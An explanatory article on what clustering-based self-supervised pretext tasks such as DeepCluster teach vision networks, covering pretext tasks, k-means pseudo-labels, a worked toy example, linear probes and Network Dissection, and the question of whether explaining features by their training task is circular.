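# Interpreting what clustering-based pretext tasks teach a neural network

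## Self-supervised learning and pretext tasks

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on targets that a program computes from the data, instead of labels that people write. In computer vision, this usually means training on an artificial exercise called a pretext task, such as predicting how far a photograph has been rotated. After training, engineers discard the task and keep the part of the network that processes images. Some methods build the task from clustering. An algorithm sorts a large set of unlabelled images into numbered groups, and the network trains to predict each image's group number. These methods work well, and their descendants are among the most widely used vision models, but it is much less clear what the group numbers mean.

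### Features and labels

A photograph enters a network as a grid of pixel values, which are a poor basis for comparing pictures because shifting a dog ten pixels to the left changes nearly every value. The feature extractor is the part of the network that turns the image into a more useful list of numbers, called its features (or representation). *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the clustering method DeepCluster, denotes the feature extractor as a function $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all the network's adjustable weights.

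Their feature extractor is a convolutional network, or convnet. Each layer of a convnet slides small filters across its input. Each filter responds strongly wherever a certain local pattern occurs, producing a map of those locations, and the next layer applies its own filters to these maps. First-layer filters often come to detect edges at various angles, while later layers respond to larger structures. AlexNet, the 2012 network that researchers used in many of the early experiments, has five convolutional layers followed by three in which every unit connects to all the outputs of the previous layer.

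Ordinary supervised training needs a label for every image. The usual source is ImageNet, whose standard training set holds 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A classifier on top of the features computes a score for each class, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training then adjusts all the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for a single image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1; a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Over $N$ images $x_n$ with labels $y_n$, and with $W$ for the weights of the classifier, the whole objective is

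$$\min_{\theta, W} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p_{\theta,W}(y_n \mid x_n).$$

This formula does not depend on where $y_n$ comes from. Training runs the same way whether a person typed "beagle" or a program produced a number by some rule. Self-supervised learning uses this by training on labels that a program generates.

Researchers use self-supervised learning partly to save money, since labelling billions of images by hand would take an enormous amount of work. Kittler, Atito and Awais (2026) give a second reason in *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering*: supervised training rewards features that separate the given classes, so the network may not capture other properties of the data.

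### Tasks whose answers a person can state

A pretext task is the artificial prediction task in self-supervised learning. It is used for the features the network learns from it, rather than for its answers. Those features are later used for a downstream task, such as classifying objects or finding them in a street scene. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) call the careful design of pretext tasks the "art and challenge" of the field, and the early ones were quite ingenious.

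Predicting rotation is the simplest of these pretext tasks. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) rotated each training photograph by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trained a convnet to predict which rotation had been applied. They argue that the network must find the main object, recognise what kind of thing it is and know which way up such things usually appear. They call the task "essentially impossible" otherwise, which seems too strong, since a strip of bright sky reveals the orientation of many outdoor photographs. Still, their maps of the network's responses peaked on eyes, noses, tails and heads, roughly where the maps peaked for a network trained on object labels.

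Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, cut a square region of each photograph into nine tiles, shuffled the tiles and trained a network to predict their order. Noroozi and Favaro fixed a list of 1,000 of the 362,880 possible orders in advance, and the label is the order's position in that list.

Noroozi and Favaro put most of their effort into blocking shortcuts, features that let a network solve the training task without learning what the designers hoped for. Neighbouring tiles share edges and colours, so a network can match borders and ignore the object. Camera lenses also displace the colour channels slightly, and a network can use this to work out where in the picture a tile came from. To block these shortcuts, they left random gaps averaging 11 pixels between tiles, shifted the colour channels at random and mixed in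 greyscale images. They also used about 69 different shuffles of every photograph, because with only one the network could learn to associate each tile's appearance with a fixed position.

Colourisation takes a grey photograph as input and its original colours as the target. In *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016), Zhang, Isola and Efros divided the range of colours into 313 bins and trained a network to predict a bin for each pixel, with a cross-entropy loss that gives extra weight to rare colours. They used bins rather than a single best guess because an apple may be red, green or yellow, and a network that minimises its average error will predict a greyish colour in between. When people were shown a real photograph and a recoloured one and asked to pick the fake, they chose wrongly 32% of the time; perfect recolouring would give 50%.

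In all three tasks, a person can state the right answer, such as "upside down", "top-left tile in the middle", or "this pixel is dull green". We therefore know what the network was supposed to predict, but, as shortcuts show, not which features it came to rely on.

### Measuring the features

Researchers have little interest in accuracy on the pretext task itself, so they test the features instead. The most common test is the linear probe. Zhang and colleagues froze their trained network, took the features from one layer at a time and trained a simple classifier on them with ImageNet's human labels. Such a classifier only computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, so its accuracy indicates how directly the class can be read from the features.

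Gidaris and colleagues compared several pretext tasks in this way. All the networks were variants of AlexNet, and the figures are the percentages of ImageNet photographs that the probe assigned to the correct class out of 1,000.

| Training of the network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| Rotation | 18.8 | 31.7 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |
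| Jigsaw puzzles | 18.2 | 28.8 | 34.0 | 33.9 | 27.1 |
| Colourisation | 12.5 | 24.5 | 30.4 | 31.5 | 30.3 |
| None (random weights) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |

The pretext tasks teach the network something about objects, since each one beats random weights at every layer and no human labels were used until the probe. With ImageNet labels, accuracy rises at every layer, but with a pretext task it peaks at the third or fourth layer and then falls, most steeply for jigsaw puzzles. This is probably because the last layers specialise in the pretext task. Ishan Misra, who worked on several of these methods, gives this explanation in his lecture notes (Misra, in *Self-Supervised Learning*). Gidaris and colleagues assume the same about a smaller experiment of their own, in which accuracy on a ten-class set dropped from about 90% at the second block of layers to 50% at the fifth.

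The other standard test is transfer. Engineers copy the pretrained weights into a network for the downstream task and continue training, usually on far fewer labelled images. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 object detection benchmark, rotation pretraining scored 54.4 in mean average precision (out of 100), compared with 56.8 for pretraining on ImageNet labels and 43.4 for random weights. On this benchmark, rotation pretraining closed most of the gap between random weights and ImageNet pretraining, using four labels that needed no human annotation.

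Misra says it is "very unclear" why a pretext task that has nothing to do with meaning should produce features that capture it. Designers hope that the pretext task aligns with the downstream task, and they find out afterwards whether it does.

### Labels without names

Clustering replaces the designer's rule with an algorithm. The usual choice is k-means, which Kittler and colleagues trace back to the 1960s. A person picks a number of groups, $k$, and the algorithm starts from $k$ provisional centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the points it has just received, and repeats the two steps until little changes. Here the points are the features of images. If $a_n$ is the number of the group that holds image $n$, and $c_j$ is the centre of group $j$, then k-means looks for centres and assignments that make

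$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert f_\theta(x_n) - c_{a_n} \rVert^2$$

as small as possible, that is, the average squared distance between an image's features and the centre of its group. DeepCluster alternates this procedure with ordinary training in which the group number $a_n$ takes the place of the human label $y_n$. A label of this kind, made by an algorithm, is a pseudo-label.

Each numbered label in the jigsaw task refers to a shuffle in a table that Noroozi and Favaro wrote before training began, so anyone can look up what shuffle 64 means. No such table exists for cluster 4,071, because people chose only k-means and the value of $k$, and the algorithm then grouped the images by the distances between their features. The numbering is arbitrary in both tasks, and exchanging the numbers of two clusters leaves the sum above unchanged. To find out what the images in cluster 4,071 have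 in common, a person has to look at them and guess. They might share a breed of dog, a camera angle, a blurred background, or something that has no name.

A concept here is a property or category that people can recognise and usually name, such as "striped" or "beach volleyball". Work on clustering often takes for granted that clusters correspond to concepts. Kittler and colleagues state this assumption explicitly at the start of their derivation: data from one concept should cluster together and lie far from the data of other concepts. The derivation depends on this assumption, but they do not test it. It could fail if, for instance, one concept were spread over fifty clusters, or if a cluster held two kinds of object with the same texture.

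It is hard to say in human terms what a network learns from training on ten thousand cluster numbers, because we lack even a first answer to refine. Rotation prediction at least has one, which is that the network learns to tell which way up a photograph is.

The term "self-supervised" has broadened, which can confuse readers of older papers. Caron and colleagues used it only for tasks like the jigsaw, which take expert knowledge to design, and presented clustering as an alternative that needs little such knowledge. Later authors, including Siméoni and colleagues, count clustering as a kind of self-supervised learning.

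### Contrastive learning and the DINO family

Around 2020, contrastive learning overtook the hand-designed tasks. It makes two altered views of one image, such as two different crops with the colours changed, and trains the network to give them similar features while pushing the features of other images away. Misra points out that this differs sharply from predicting a rotation. To predict the rotation, a network has to keep it in its features, even though a rotated cat is still a cat, whereas contrastive training rewards features that discard it. Contrastive learning also compares many images at once, as clustering does, while a jigsaw task uses one image at a time. Some later methods stopped pushing features apart and found other ways to prevent all images from receiving the same features.

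Meta's DINO models combine agreement between views with a form of clustering. A network learns to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on another view of the same image. The output is a set of probabilities over prototypes, which are learned vectors that each stand for one cluster. Kittler and colleagues place DeepCluster first in the line of methods that led to DINO. According to Meta AI's *Introducing DINOv3*, the first DINO had 80 million parameters and was trained on 1 million images, while the third has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.7 billion images. In a shortened training run on its final mix of data, DINOv3 reached 87.2% on the ImageNet linear probe. The 38.7% for rotation came from a far smaller network, so the pretext task accounts for only part of the difference. Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Prototypes Collapse*, judge that methods with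 prototypes now rival those trained on images with captions.

In 2026 DINOv3 is widely used. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for medical ultrasound, includes it as a strong general-purpose baseline, and *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) lists it with SigLIP2 and SAM3 among the leading vision models. US national laboratories use it with SAM3 to label structures in X-ray scans of grapevine stems. According to Meta AI's *How Meta’s AI Models Are Powering the First Wave of Genesis Mission* (2026), a job that took experts a month now takes 15 minutes.

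Use of the DINO models has outpaced understanding of them. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) still describe the mechanisms behind the models' features as unclear, and they retrained DINO in more than twenty variants to investigate. One test used the features to match corresponding points, such as the same body part, on two different objects of one category. A stripped-down DINO that compared only two large crops of each image matched 31.2% of the points, almost as many as the 32.0% matched by the full recipe. Training on pairs of crops from different images of the same ImageNet category lowered the figure to 7.3%. The ability to match points therefore depends heavily on agreement between views of the same image, but this leaves open what any single prototype represents.

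Engineers already treat clusters as concepts. To choose training images for DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion Instagram pictures, ran k-means at five levels, from 200 million small clusters to 25,000 large ones, and sampled evenly across the clusters. They write that this guarantees "a balanced coverage of all visual concepts appearing on the web", which is true only if the clusters correspond to those concepts.

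## How DeepCluster makes its own training labels

DeepCluster alternates between clustering the images and training the network for one epoch (one pass through the training images). Training changes the features, so k-means clusters the images again before each new epoch. Caron and colleagues trained AlexNet this way for 500 epochs on ImageNet, which took 12 days on a single graphics processor.

### From a photograph to a cluster number

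DeepCluster first removes the colour from each image with a fixed Sobel filter, whose weights don't change during training. The filter averages the three colour channels into grey, then measures how sharply the brightness changes from left to right and from top to bottom. Caron and colleagues added it because, in a network trained on raw colour images, most first-layer filters captured only colour, which helps little in classifying objects. Because the network never receives colour, k-means also cannot group images merely because they show red things.

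To compute features for clustering, the network processes only the central square of each photograph. In the code Facebook released with the paper, these features are the 4,096 outputs of the second of AlexNet's three fully connected layers. Linear probes usually test the five earlier convolutional layers, so they don't directly evaluate the features that k-means clustered.

Three operations prepare these numbers for k-means. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the 256 directions in which the features vary most across the dataset. Whitening rescales those directions so that the features vary equally along each. Length normalisation then divides each image's list of numbers by its length (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers), so that k-means compares images by the pattern of their responses, regardless of overall strength.

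Call the resulting list $z_n$ for image $n$. With $k = 10{,}000$, k-means then looks for the centres and assignments that solve

$$\min_{C} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \; \min_{y_n \in \{0,1\}^k} \lVert z_n - C y_n \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_n^\top 1_k = 1.$$

This is the k-means objective from the previous section in the notation of Caron and colleagues. The columns of the matrix $C$ are the $k$ centres, or centroids. Each $y_n$ is a list of $k$ zeros and ones, and the condition on the right requires exactly one 1, so $C y_n$ is a single centroid. Facebook's code runs 20 rounds of k-means from randomly chosen starting points, with a new random seed every epoch. Clustering takes about a third of the training time because the network first has to process the whole dataset to produce the features.

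DeepCluster keeps only the assignments from its clustering step. Caron and colleagues "make no use of the centroid matrix" and discard it, so anyone who later wants to interpret a cluster has only the list of images in it. Facebook published such a list for the last epoch, pairing each image file with a cluster number.

### Training on the numbers

The network now trains on the assignments as if a person had supplied them:

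$$\min_{\theta, W} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(g_W(f_\theta(x_n)),\, y_n\big).$$

Here $g_W$ is the classifier, a final layer with one output per cluster, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss.

K-means sorts the central square of each photograph, but the network trains on a crop of random size and shape, mirrored half the time. From this crop, it learns to predict the cluster number that k-means gave the central square. One crop may show most of a dog and the next only its ear. To predict the same number from both, the network has to rely on something they share, so its features become less sensitive to position, scale and mirroring.

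The program also resets the final layer to random weights at the start of every epoch. The new cluster numbers have no fixed relation to the old ones, so a final layer trained on the old numbers would be useless. Only the layers below it keep their weights from one epoch to the next.

No gradient passes through k-means, so the network only learns to predict an existing grouping and gets no signal about how images should be grouped. *DDCL* (2026), which proposes an end-to-end version, treats this as DeepCluster's fundamental limitation. *Converge to Surprise* (2026) points out that the labels still depend on the network's weights, because k-means computes them from the current features. The images, the current weights and the random initialization of k-means therefore fully determine the pseudo-labels.

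### Degenerate solutions

A method that learns both the labels and the classifier can make its task trivially easy. If every image had the same features and the same label, all the distances in the first formula would be zero and the classifier would always be right, so both formulas would reach their minimum with useless features.

Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *Self-Labelling via Simultaneous Clustering and Representation Learning*, explain why alternating between clustering and training helps to avoid this. While k-means runs, the features are fixed, so the centroids have to spread out to cover them. While the network trains, the labels are fixed, and lowering the cross-entropy tends to push images with different labels apart. The drawback, they note, is that the two steps reduce different quantities, so DeepCluster has no single objective and it is hard to work out whether or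 where training will settle.

Caron and colleagues added two safeguards, one of which deals with empty clusters. A cluster can lose all its images during k-means if each is nearer to another centroid, and if this kept happening, all the images could end up in one cluster. When a cluster becomes empty, the program picks a non-empty cluster at random, copies its centroid with a small random shift, and divides that cluster's images between the two centroids.

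The other safeguard is for cases where a few clusters hold nearly all the images. Suppose a million images are split into 10,000 clusters, and 9,999 of those clusters contain one image each. A network could ignore its input and always give the big cluster a probability of 99%, spreading the rest over the others. Its average loss would be only about 0.15, so using the images could reduce the loss only slightly.

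To prevent this, DeepCluster draws training images evenly across clusters, which has the same effect as dividing each image's loss by the size of its cluster. In the example, the lowest loss a constant output can achieve then rises to $\log 10{,}000$, or about 9.2. On ImageNet, each of the 10,000 clusters supplies about 130 training examples per epoch, whatever its size, so small, odd clusters influence the network as much as large ones. Each image in a cluster of 13 appears about ten times per epoch, while about a tenth of the images in a cluster of 1,300 appear.

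In a follow-up paper, *Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data* (2019), Caron and other researchers call both safeguards "workarounds". The term seems fair because neither safeguard follows from the two formulas.

### One cycle by hand

As a small example, suppose the network gives each of six images just two features, which place the images at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (5,5), (5,6) and (6,5). K-means then sorts them into two clusters, starting with centroids at (0,0) and (1,0).

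In the first round, (0,0) and (0,1) join the first centroid and the other four points join the second. The point (5,5), for instance, has a squared distance of 50 from (0,0) and 41 from (1,0). The centroids move to the averages of their groups, (0, 1/2) and (17/4, 4). In the second round, (1,0) moves to the first group, because its squared distance is now 1.25 from the first centroid and about 26.6 from the second. The new averages are (1/3, 1/3) and (16/3, 16/3), and a third round changes nothing. The average squared distance between a point and its centroid is 4/9, or about 0.44.

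The program keeps the six labels and discards the centroids. The border between the clusters is the line $x + y = 17/3$, where points are equally far from both centroids.

Now the network trains for one epoch. Training pushes image C, at (1,0), towards label 1, but the network uses the same weights for every image, so a change that helps with images D, E and F can also move C. Suppose C ends up at (4,4), across the border, and the other images stay where they were.

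| Image | Features | Pseudo-label | Features after training | New pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0,0) | 1 | (0,0) | 1 |
| B | (0,1) | 1 | (0,1) | 1 |
| C | (1,0) | 1 | (4,4) | 2 |
| D | (5,5) | 2 | (5,5) | 2 |
| E | (5,6) | 2 | (5,6) | 2 |
| F | (6,5) | 2 | (6,5) | 2 |

When k-means runs again, it puts A and B in one cluster, centred at (0, 1/2), and the other four images in a second, centred at (5, 5). The numbering of the clusters is arbitrary. In the next epoch, the network learns to give C the same label as D, E and F. Training images are drawn equally from both clusters, so A now appears about twice as often as D.

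The average squared distance has risen from 0.44 to 0.75. This can happen even when both steps work correctly, because the training step lowers the cross-entropy but doesn't keep the k-means objective from rising. It is a small example of a problem Asano and colleagues describe, which is that the two steps have no common objective.

The toy example leaves out the network. It assumes C's jump, whereas in DeepCluster such moves result from about 5,000 weight updates per epoch. The example also omits the Sobel filter, the random crops, the new final layer, the repair of empty clusters and the three operations that prepare the features.

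Of these three, whitening would change the example most. The original six points vary mainly along the diagonal that separates the two groups and only slightly across it. The difference between the groups accounts for 97% of the points' total squared distance from their overall average. Whitening stretches the points across the diagonal until they vary equally in both directions, which lowers that share to about 50%. The same two groups are still the best clustering, but with real features this stretching could let a minor variation determine which cluster an image joins.

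### Starting from random filters

In the first epoch, k-means clusters the features of an untrained network, yet the resulting labels are better than noise. Caron and colleagues cite Noroozi and Favaro's result that a classifier trained with human labels on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights reaches 12% accuracy on ImageNet, whereas guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

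Caron and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of a convnet. Even a random filter responds to one local pattern wherever it occurs, so photographs with similar arrangements of light and dark tend to receive similar features. They also used an untrained network's features to find the nearest neighbours of some photographs. The neighbours matched well for a sunset, which has a simple layout, but not for a more complex photograph. DeepCluster starts from this weak signal. Its first clusters group images by rough visual similarity, and training on them can produce better features for the next clustering.

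Mustapha, Khreich and Masri (2022), in *A Deep Dive into Deep Cluster*, tested how much depends on that first grouping. They ran k-means on the features of untrained networks and compared the clusters with human labels, which DeepCluster never uses. They measured the match with normalised mutual information (NMI), a score for how well one grouping predicts another, which is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. They called this first score the initial alignment.

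Researchers measured the initial alignment for 100 sets of random weights on each of three datasets. They then ran DeepCluster from a selection of these weights that covered the whole range of alignments, and tested the resulting features with a linear probe. In a second experiment, they kept the random weights the same and varied the number of clusters.

| Dataset | Clusters in first experiment | Initial alignment | Probe accuracy as alignment rises | Probe accuracy with more clusters |
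|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (grey pictures of clothing) | 5 | 0.37 to 0.41 | No clear trend | Falls |
| SVHN (digits on house fronts) | 200 | 0.04 to 0.16 | Rises | Rises |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) | 1,000 | 0.065 to 0.085 | Rises | Rises |

Mustapha and colleagues explain both trends by how well random filters suit the images. Pictures of clothing are so simple that random filters already place similar items close together. A few clusters are enough, and adding more forces the network to separate nearly identical images. In photographs, random filters bring together only images with very similar shapes. If there are few clusters, frogs and horses may share one, and the network learns noise. Increasing the number makes each cluster cover a smaller region, where the images resemble one another. They think this is why Caron and colleagues got better results on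 ImageNet with 10,000 clusters than with 1,000, the number of classes.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for photographs is weak. The CIFAR-10 alignments span only 0.02, and sorting its 50,000 training images into 1,000 clusters at random would score about 0.02. SVHN gives stronger support, with a wider range of alignments, but its results also depended heavily on chance. With 100 or 500 clusters, accuracy ranged from about 25% to 60% over repeated runs. The number of PCA directions hardly mattered. On CIFAR-10 with a full-size AlexNet, accuracy stayed between 64.8% and 65.5% with 32 to 256 directions.

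Mustapha and colleagues also tested whether the network needs new clusters every epoch. They stopped reclustering at various points and trained on the latest labels from then on. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, reclustering to the end raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. On SVHN, the labels from the first clustering gave better accuracy than clustering for 10, 30, 50 or 100 epochs.

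They conclude that repeated clustering contributes very little, but their appendix gives some reason to doubt this. With the full-size AlexNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 62.0% when reclustering stopped after 15 epochs and 67.0% when it continued for all 100. They did not run this test on ImageNet, and they acknowledge that they used medium-sized datasets and small networks.

On SVHN, the network learned useful features from labels that came entirely from random filters. Good features are therefore weak evidence that the cluster numbers stand for anything a person would recognise.

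### Later changes to the labelling step

Later methods still trained the network to predict cluster numbers, but assigned those numbers differently. In SeLa (short for self-labelling), Asano and colleagues stopped using k-means and instead chose the labels that best fit the network's current predictions while giving every label to the same number of images. A fast approximate method solves this optimal transport problem for all of ImageNet in about two minutes. Assigning labels and training the network now lower the same cross-entropy loss, and equal cluster sizes rule out one giant cluster. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) introduced SwAV, which applies the equal-size condition within each small batch of images, so training no longer has to wait for a pass over the whole dataset. The label becomes a set of proportions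 over 3,000 trainable prototypes, and the network predicts the label of one view of an image from another view.

The same paper introduced DeepCluster-v2, which goes back to k-means but keeps the centroids and compares the network's features with them directly. This avoids the disruption of learning a new final layer every epoch. On the ImageNet linear probe, with a deeper network than AlexNet, DeepCluster-v2 reached 75.2% and SwAV 75.3%, so replacing k-means made almost no difference to accuracy there. SwAV's practical advantage is that it can train on datasets too large to process more than once.

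## Explaining a trained network versus explaining its training task

A person who knows every step of DeepCluster's training may still want to know what the finished features respond to, what a particular cluster contains, and why this training produced these features rather than others. Each question needs different evidence. Researchers can learn what a feature responds to by running images through the finished network and recording the responses. They can learn what a cluster contains by looking at its images, without using the network. To explain why the features arose, they have to compare DeepCluster's training with training that differed in a known way.

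Most work so far has described trained networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes this point about research on networks' internal mechanisms, and calls for more work on how and why those mechanisms form. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining why a model gave a particular output for a particular input has limited scientific value, and that researchers should ask why the model developed that behaviour during training.

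### What the finished features respond to

To examine DeepCluster's filters, Caron and colleagues adjusted an artificial image to maximize a filter's response, and searched up to 10 million Flickr photographs for the nine that activated the filter most. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, some filters' nine photographs show the same kind of object. Other filters seem to respond to style, such as a blurred background or the look of a drawing, and some respond to textures that earlier layers already detect. In VGG-16, a deeper convnet, some filters seem to respond to eyes, faces, fingers or groups of people.

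These pictures are suggestive, but nine photographs out of millions are extreme cases and show little about the moderate responses that make up most of a filter's output. Caron and colleagues also picked the VGG-16 examples by hand. For AlexNet, they show 100 filters without picking the clearest, leaving out only filters whose photographs show people.

Their linear probes give a broader measure. On ImageNet, accuracy was 12.9% from AlexNet's first layer, 38.2% from the third, 39.8% from the fourth and 36.1% from the fifth. The low first-layer accuracy is probably due to the Sobel filter, which removes colour. The decline after the fourth layer fits the finding that some last-layer filters only repeat textures. Training on ImageNet labels raised accuracy by 14.4 points at the fifth layer but only 6 points at the third. The figures for layers three to five are within two points of those for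 rotation prediction, a different task. A probe can thus measure how well features predict object classes without distinguishing the tasks that produced them.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how well individual filters match concepts. They assembled images with labelled regions for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each filter $k$, they marked the places in each image $x$ where the response was among the filter's highest 0.5%. If $M_k(x)$ is the marked region and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the score is

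$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|},$$

which is the area the two regions share, divided by the area they cover together. A filter counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This is a low bar: if each region covered 100 pixels, sharing eight would be enough. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold does not alter the ranking of networks. They also asked people to judge the labels for last-layer filters that people could interpret. The judges accepted 71% of them, compared with 91% of descriptions written by other people.

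An extended study by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, covered twelve self-supervised networks, including ones trained on jigsaw and colourisation tasks but not DeepCluster. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors, while a network trained on labelled scenes had detectors for the largest number of different concepts.

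The colourisation network had almost no colour detectors, which Bau and colleagues take as a sign that filters come to represent the concepts the training task requires. This evidence seems weak, because the network receives only grey images, and that explains the missing detectors at least as well as the task does. Its filters could at best respond to things that usually have a certain colour, such as grass, and such filters would help with the task.

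The shortage of object detectors in 2017 reflects the tasks and networks of that time, and does not hold for all training without labels. *UniMoCo* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2021) applied Network Dissection to ResNet-50, another deep convnet. Contrastive training without labels produced more detectors than ordinary training on ImageNet labels, counting all kinds of concept together. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) matched individual neurons in four vision transformers, a newer type of network, with common English words. In DINOv2, the share of neurons matching objects rose steeply in the last layer. In a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, the neurons tended more towards textures and materials.

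### Why one answer does not supply the others

Bau and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the features from the clusters. They took the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, and replaced each filter's response with a random mixture of all 256. Together, the mixtures formed a rotation, which a later layer can undo. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Zhou and colleagues then rotated the features of a similar network and retrained the layers above them, reaching 51.7% accuracy with the rotated features and 51.9% with the original ones.

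A rotation $Q$ also leaves the distance between any two images' features unchanged:

$$\lVert Qa - Qb \rVert = \lVert a - b \rVert.$$

K-means groups images using only the distances between their feature vectors. Rotating the vectors just before clustering preserves those distances, so k-means would put every image in the same cluster as before if it started from the same images. But far fewer of the individual features would match a concept after the rotation. Knowing what each cluster contains therefore does not tell us what the individual features respond to.

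The same difficulty arises with a real cluster shown in *Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data*. The cluster contains drawings, most of which came from one make of scanner. A reader can see that they are drawings but cannot tell whether the network grouped them by their pen lines or by some trace of the scanner.

Similar features can also come from different kinds of training, so finding a feature that responds to primates, for example, does not tell us which kind produced it. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested whether single numbers in a transformer's features could separate broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as primates or fish, from the rest. At least one number scored above 0.70 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation) for nine of the twelve groups in DINOv2, which trains without labels, and for eleven in a transformer trained on labels. The supervised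 network had more such numbers for most groups (107 for primates, against 30), so labels seem to sharpen this organisation without being needed to create it.

### What would change if the task changed

An explanation of why the features arose is a claim about what would happen under different training. If clustering taught the network to respond to blur, then training on sufficiently different clusters should weaken that response. Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress by whether researchers can predict the outcome of training, intervene during it and, eventually, design it to produce a chosen result. They add that these abilities are necessary but not sufficient, since researchers can predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what causes it.

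Caron and colleagues changed one part of DeepCluster at a time. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that a linear probe classified correctly. These figures average over ten crops of each photograph, so they differ from the single-crop figures above.

| Version of DeepCluster | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.4 | 32.3 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 38.2 |
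| Graph-based clustering | 13.5 | 32.4 | 40.8 | 40.5 | 37.8 |
| Flickr photographs | 13.5 | 30.9 | 38.0 | 34.5 | 31.4 |
| Raw colour input | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 30.6 |

The graph-based algorithm links each image to its five nearest neighbours and forms clusters along the links, without a preset number of clusters. Its clusters varied much more in size than those of k-means. Nearly a third held fewer than ten images, and the largest held about 3,000. Yet accuracy stayed within one point of k-means at every layer, and transfer to PASCAL VOC object detection was also similar (54.4, against 55.4 for k-means). Useful features evidently do not depend on the exact clusters that k-means finds. The features themselves may still differ, since the rotation experiment shows that equally accurate features can look very different when examined individually.

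Training with 10,000 clusters gave better results than training with 1,000 on a PASCAL VOC classification test, although Caron and colleagues write that one would have expected 1,000 to work best. They trained for 300 epochs with every number of clusters, which they acknowledge may not be a fair comparison. Still, knowing the whole training procedure was not enough to predict which number would work best.

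The Flickr version replaced ImageNet with a million random photographs, which are less focused on single objects and much less balanced across categories. The drop on PASCAL VOC was modest, from 55.4 to 53.0 for detection and from 73.7 to 69.3 for classification. It was much larger in the follow-up paper on non-curated data, which used VGG-16 and a probe on the last convolutional layer. ImageNet accuracy fell from 48.4% to 34.1% when DeepCluster trained on Flickr photographs, while rotation prediction stayed at about 33% with either training set. DeepCluster thus lost nearly all of its advantage over rotation prediction. Much of what it had learned about ImageNet's classes seems to have depended on how people had selected and balanced the photographs, even though it never used their labels.

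Raw colour input improved the first layer's score by 4.6 points but lowered the fifth's by 7.6. The clustering algorithm was the same with or without raw colour, so an explanation that mentions only the clustering would miss this effect.

These comparisons mostly concern accuracy and do not show whether the filters for blur or drawings would disappear under a different task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, come closer to testing how a task shapes features. They trained DINO and CLIP, which learns from captions, with the same architecture, images and settings, and the two reached similar ImageNet accuracy. CLIP's features captured more about object categories and text in the image, while DINO's responded more to colours and styles. Because the training was otherwise the same, the difference must come from the objectives and the captions.

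*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reports a similar contrast. DINO's strongest internal connections are in the shallow and middle layers, where the paper finds mainly colours and textures. This is hard to reconcile with the object neurons that Dorszewski and colleagues found in DINOv2's last layer. However, DINOv2 is a later model trained on 142 million images, so its objective may not explain the difference.

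Following a single training run can also narrow down an explanation. *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning* (Ben-Shaul, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied a method whose loss has two parts. One pulls together the features of altered versions of the same image, and the other, called regularisation, stops all features from becoming alike. Neither part uses object classes. Even so, when each training image was assigned to the class whose average features were nearest to its own, about 41% of images were assigned to the correct class out of 100.

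Most of the grouping of altered versions of the same input happened early in training, but grouping by class improved throughout. Ben-Shaul and colleagues attribute the later improvement to regularisation. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but training several networks with different amounts of regularisation would test it more directly. Researchers also try to derive mathematically what such training objectives favour, without relying on individual runs.

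### Is the explanation circular?

DeepCluster computes its labels from its own features, so explaining the features by the task may seem to go round in a circle. The argument can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. The task rewards only the prediction of cluster numbers.
2. The cluster numbers come only from the network's own features.
3. To say what the task requires, one must therefore first say what those features capture.
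4. But what the features capture is what the task was supposed to explain.

If all this were right, any explanation of the task would presuppose an explanation of the features.

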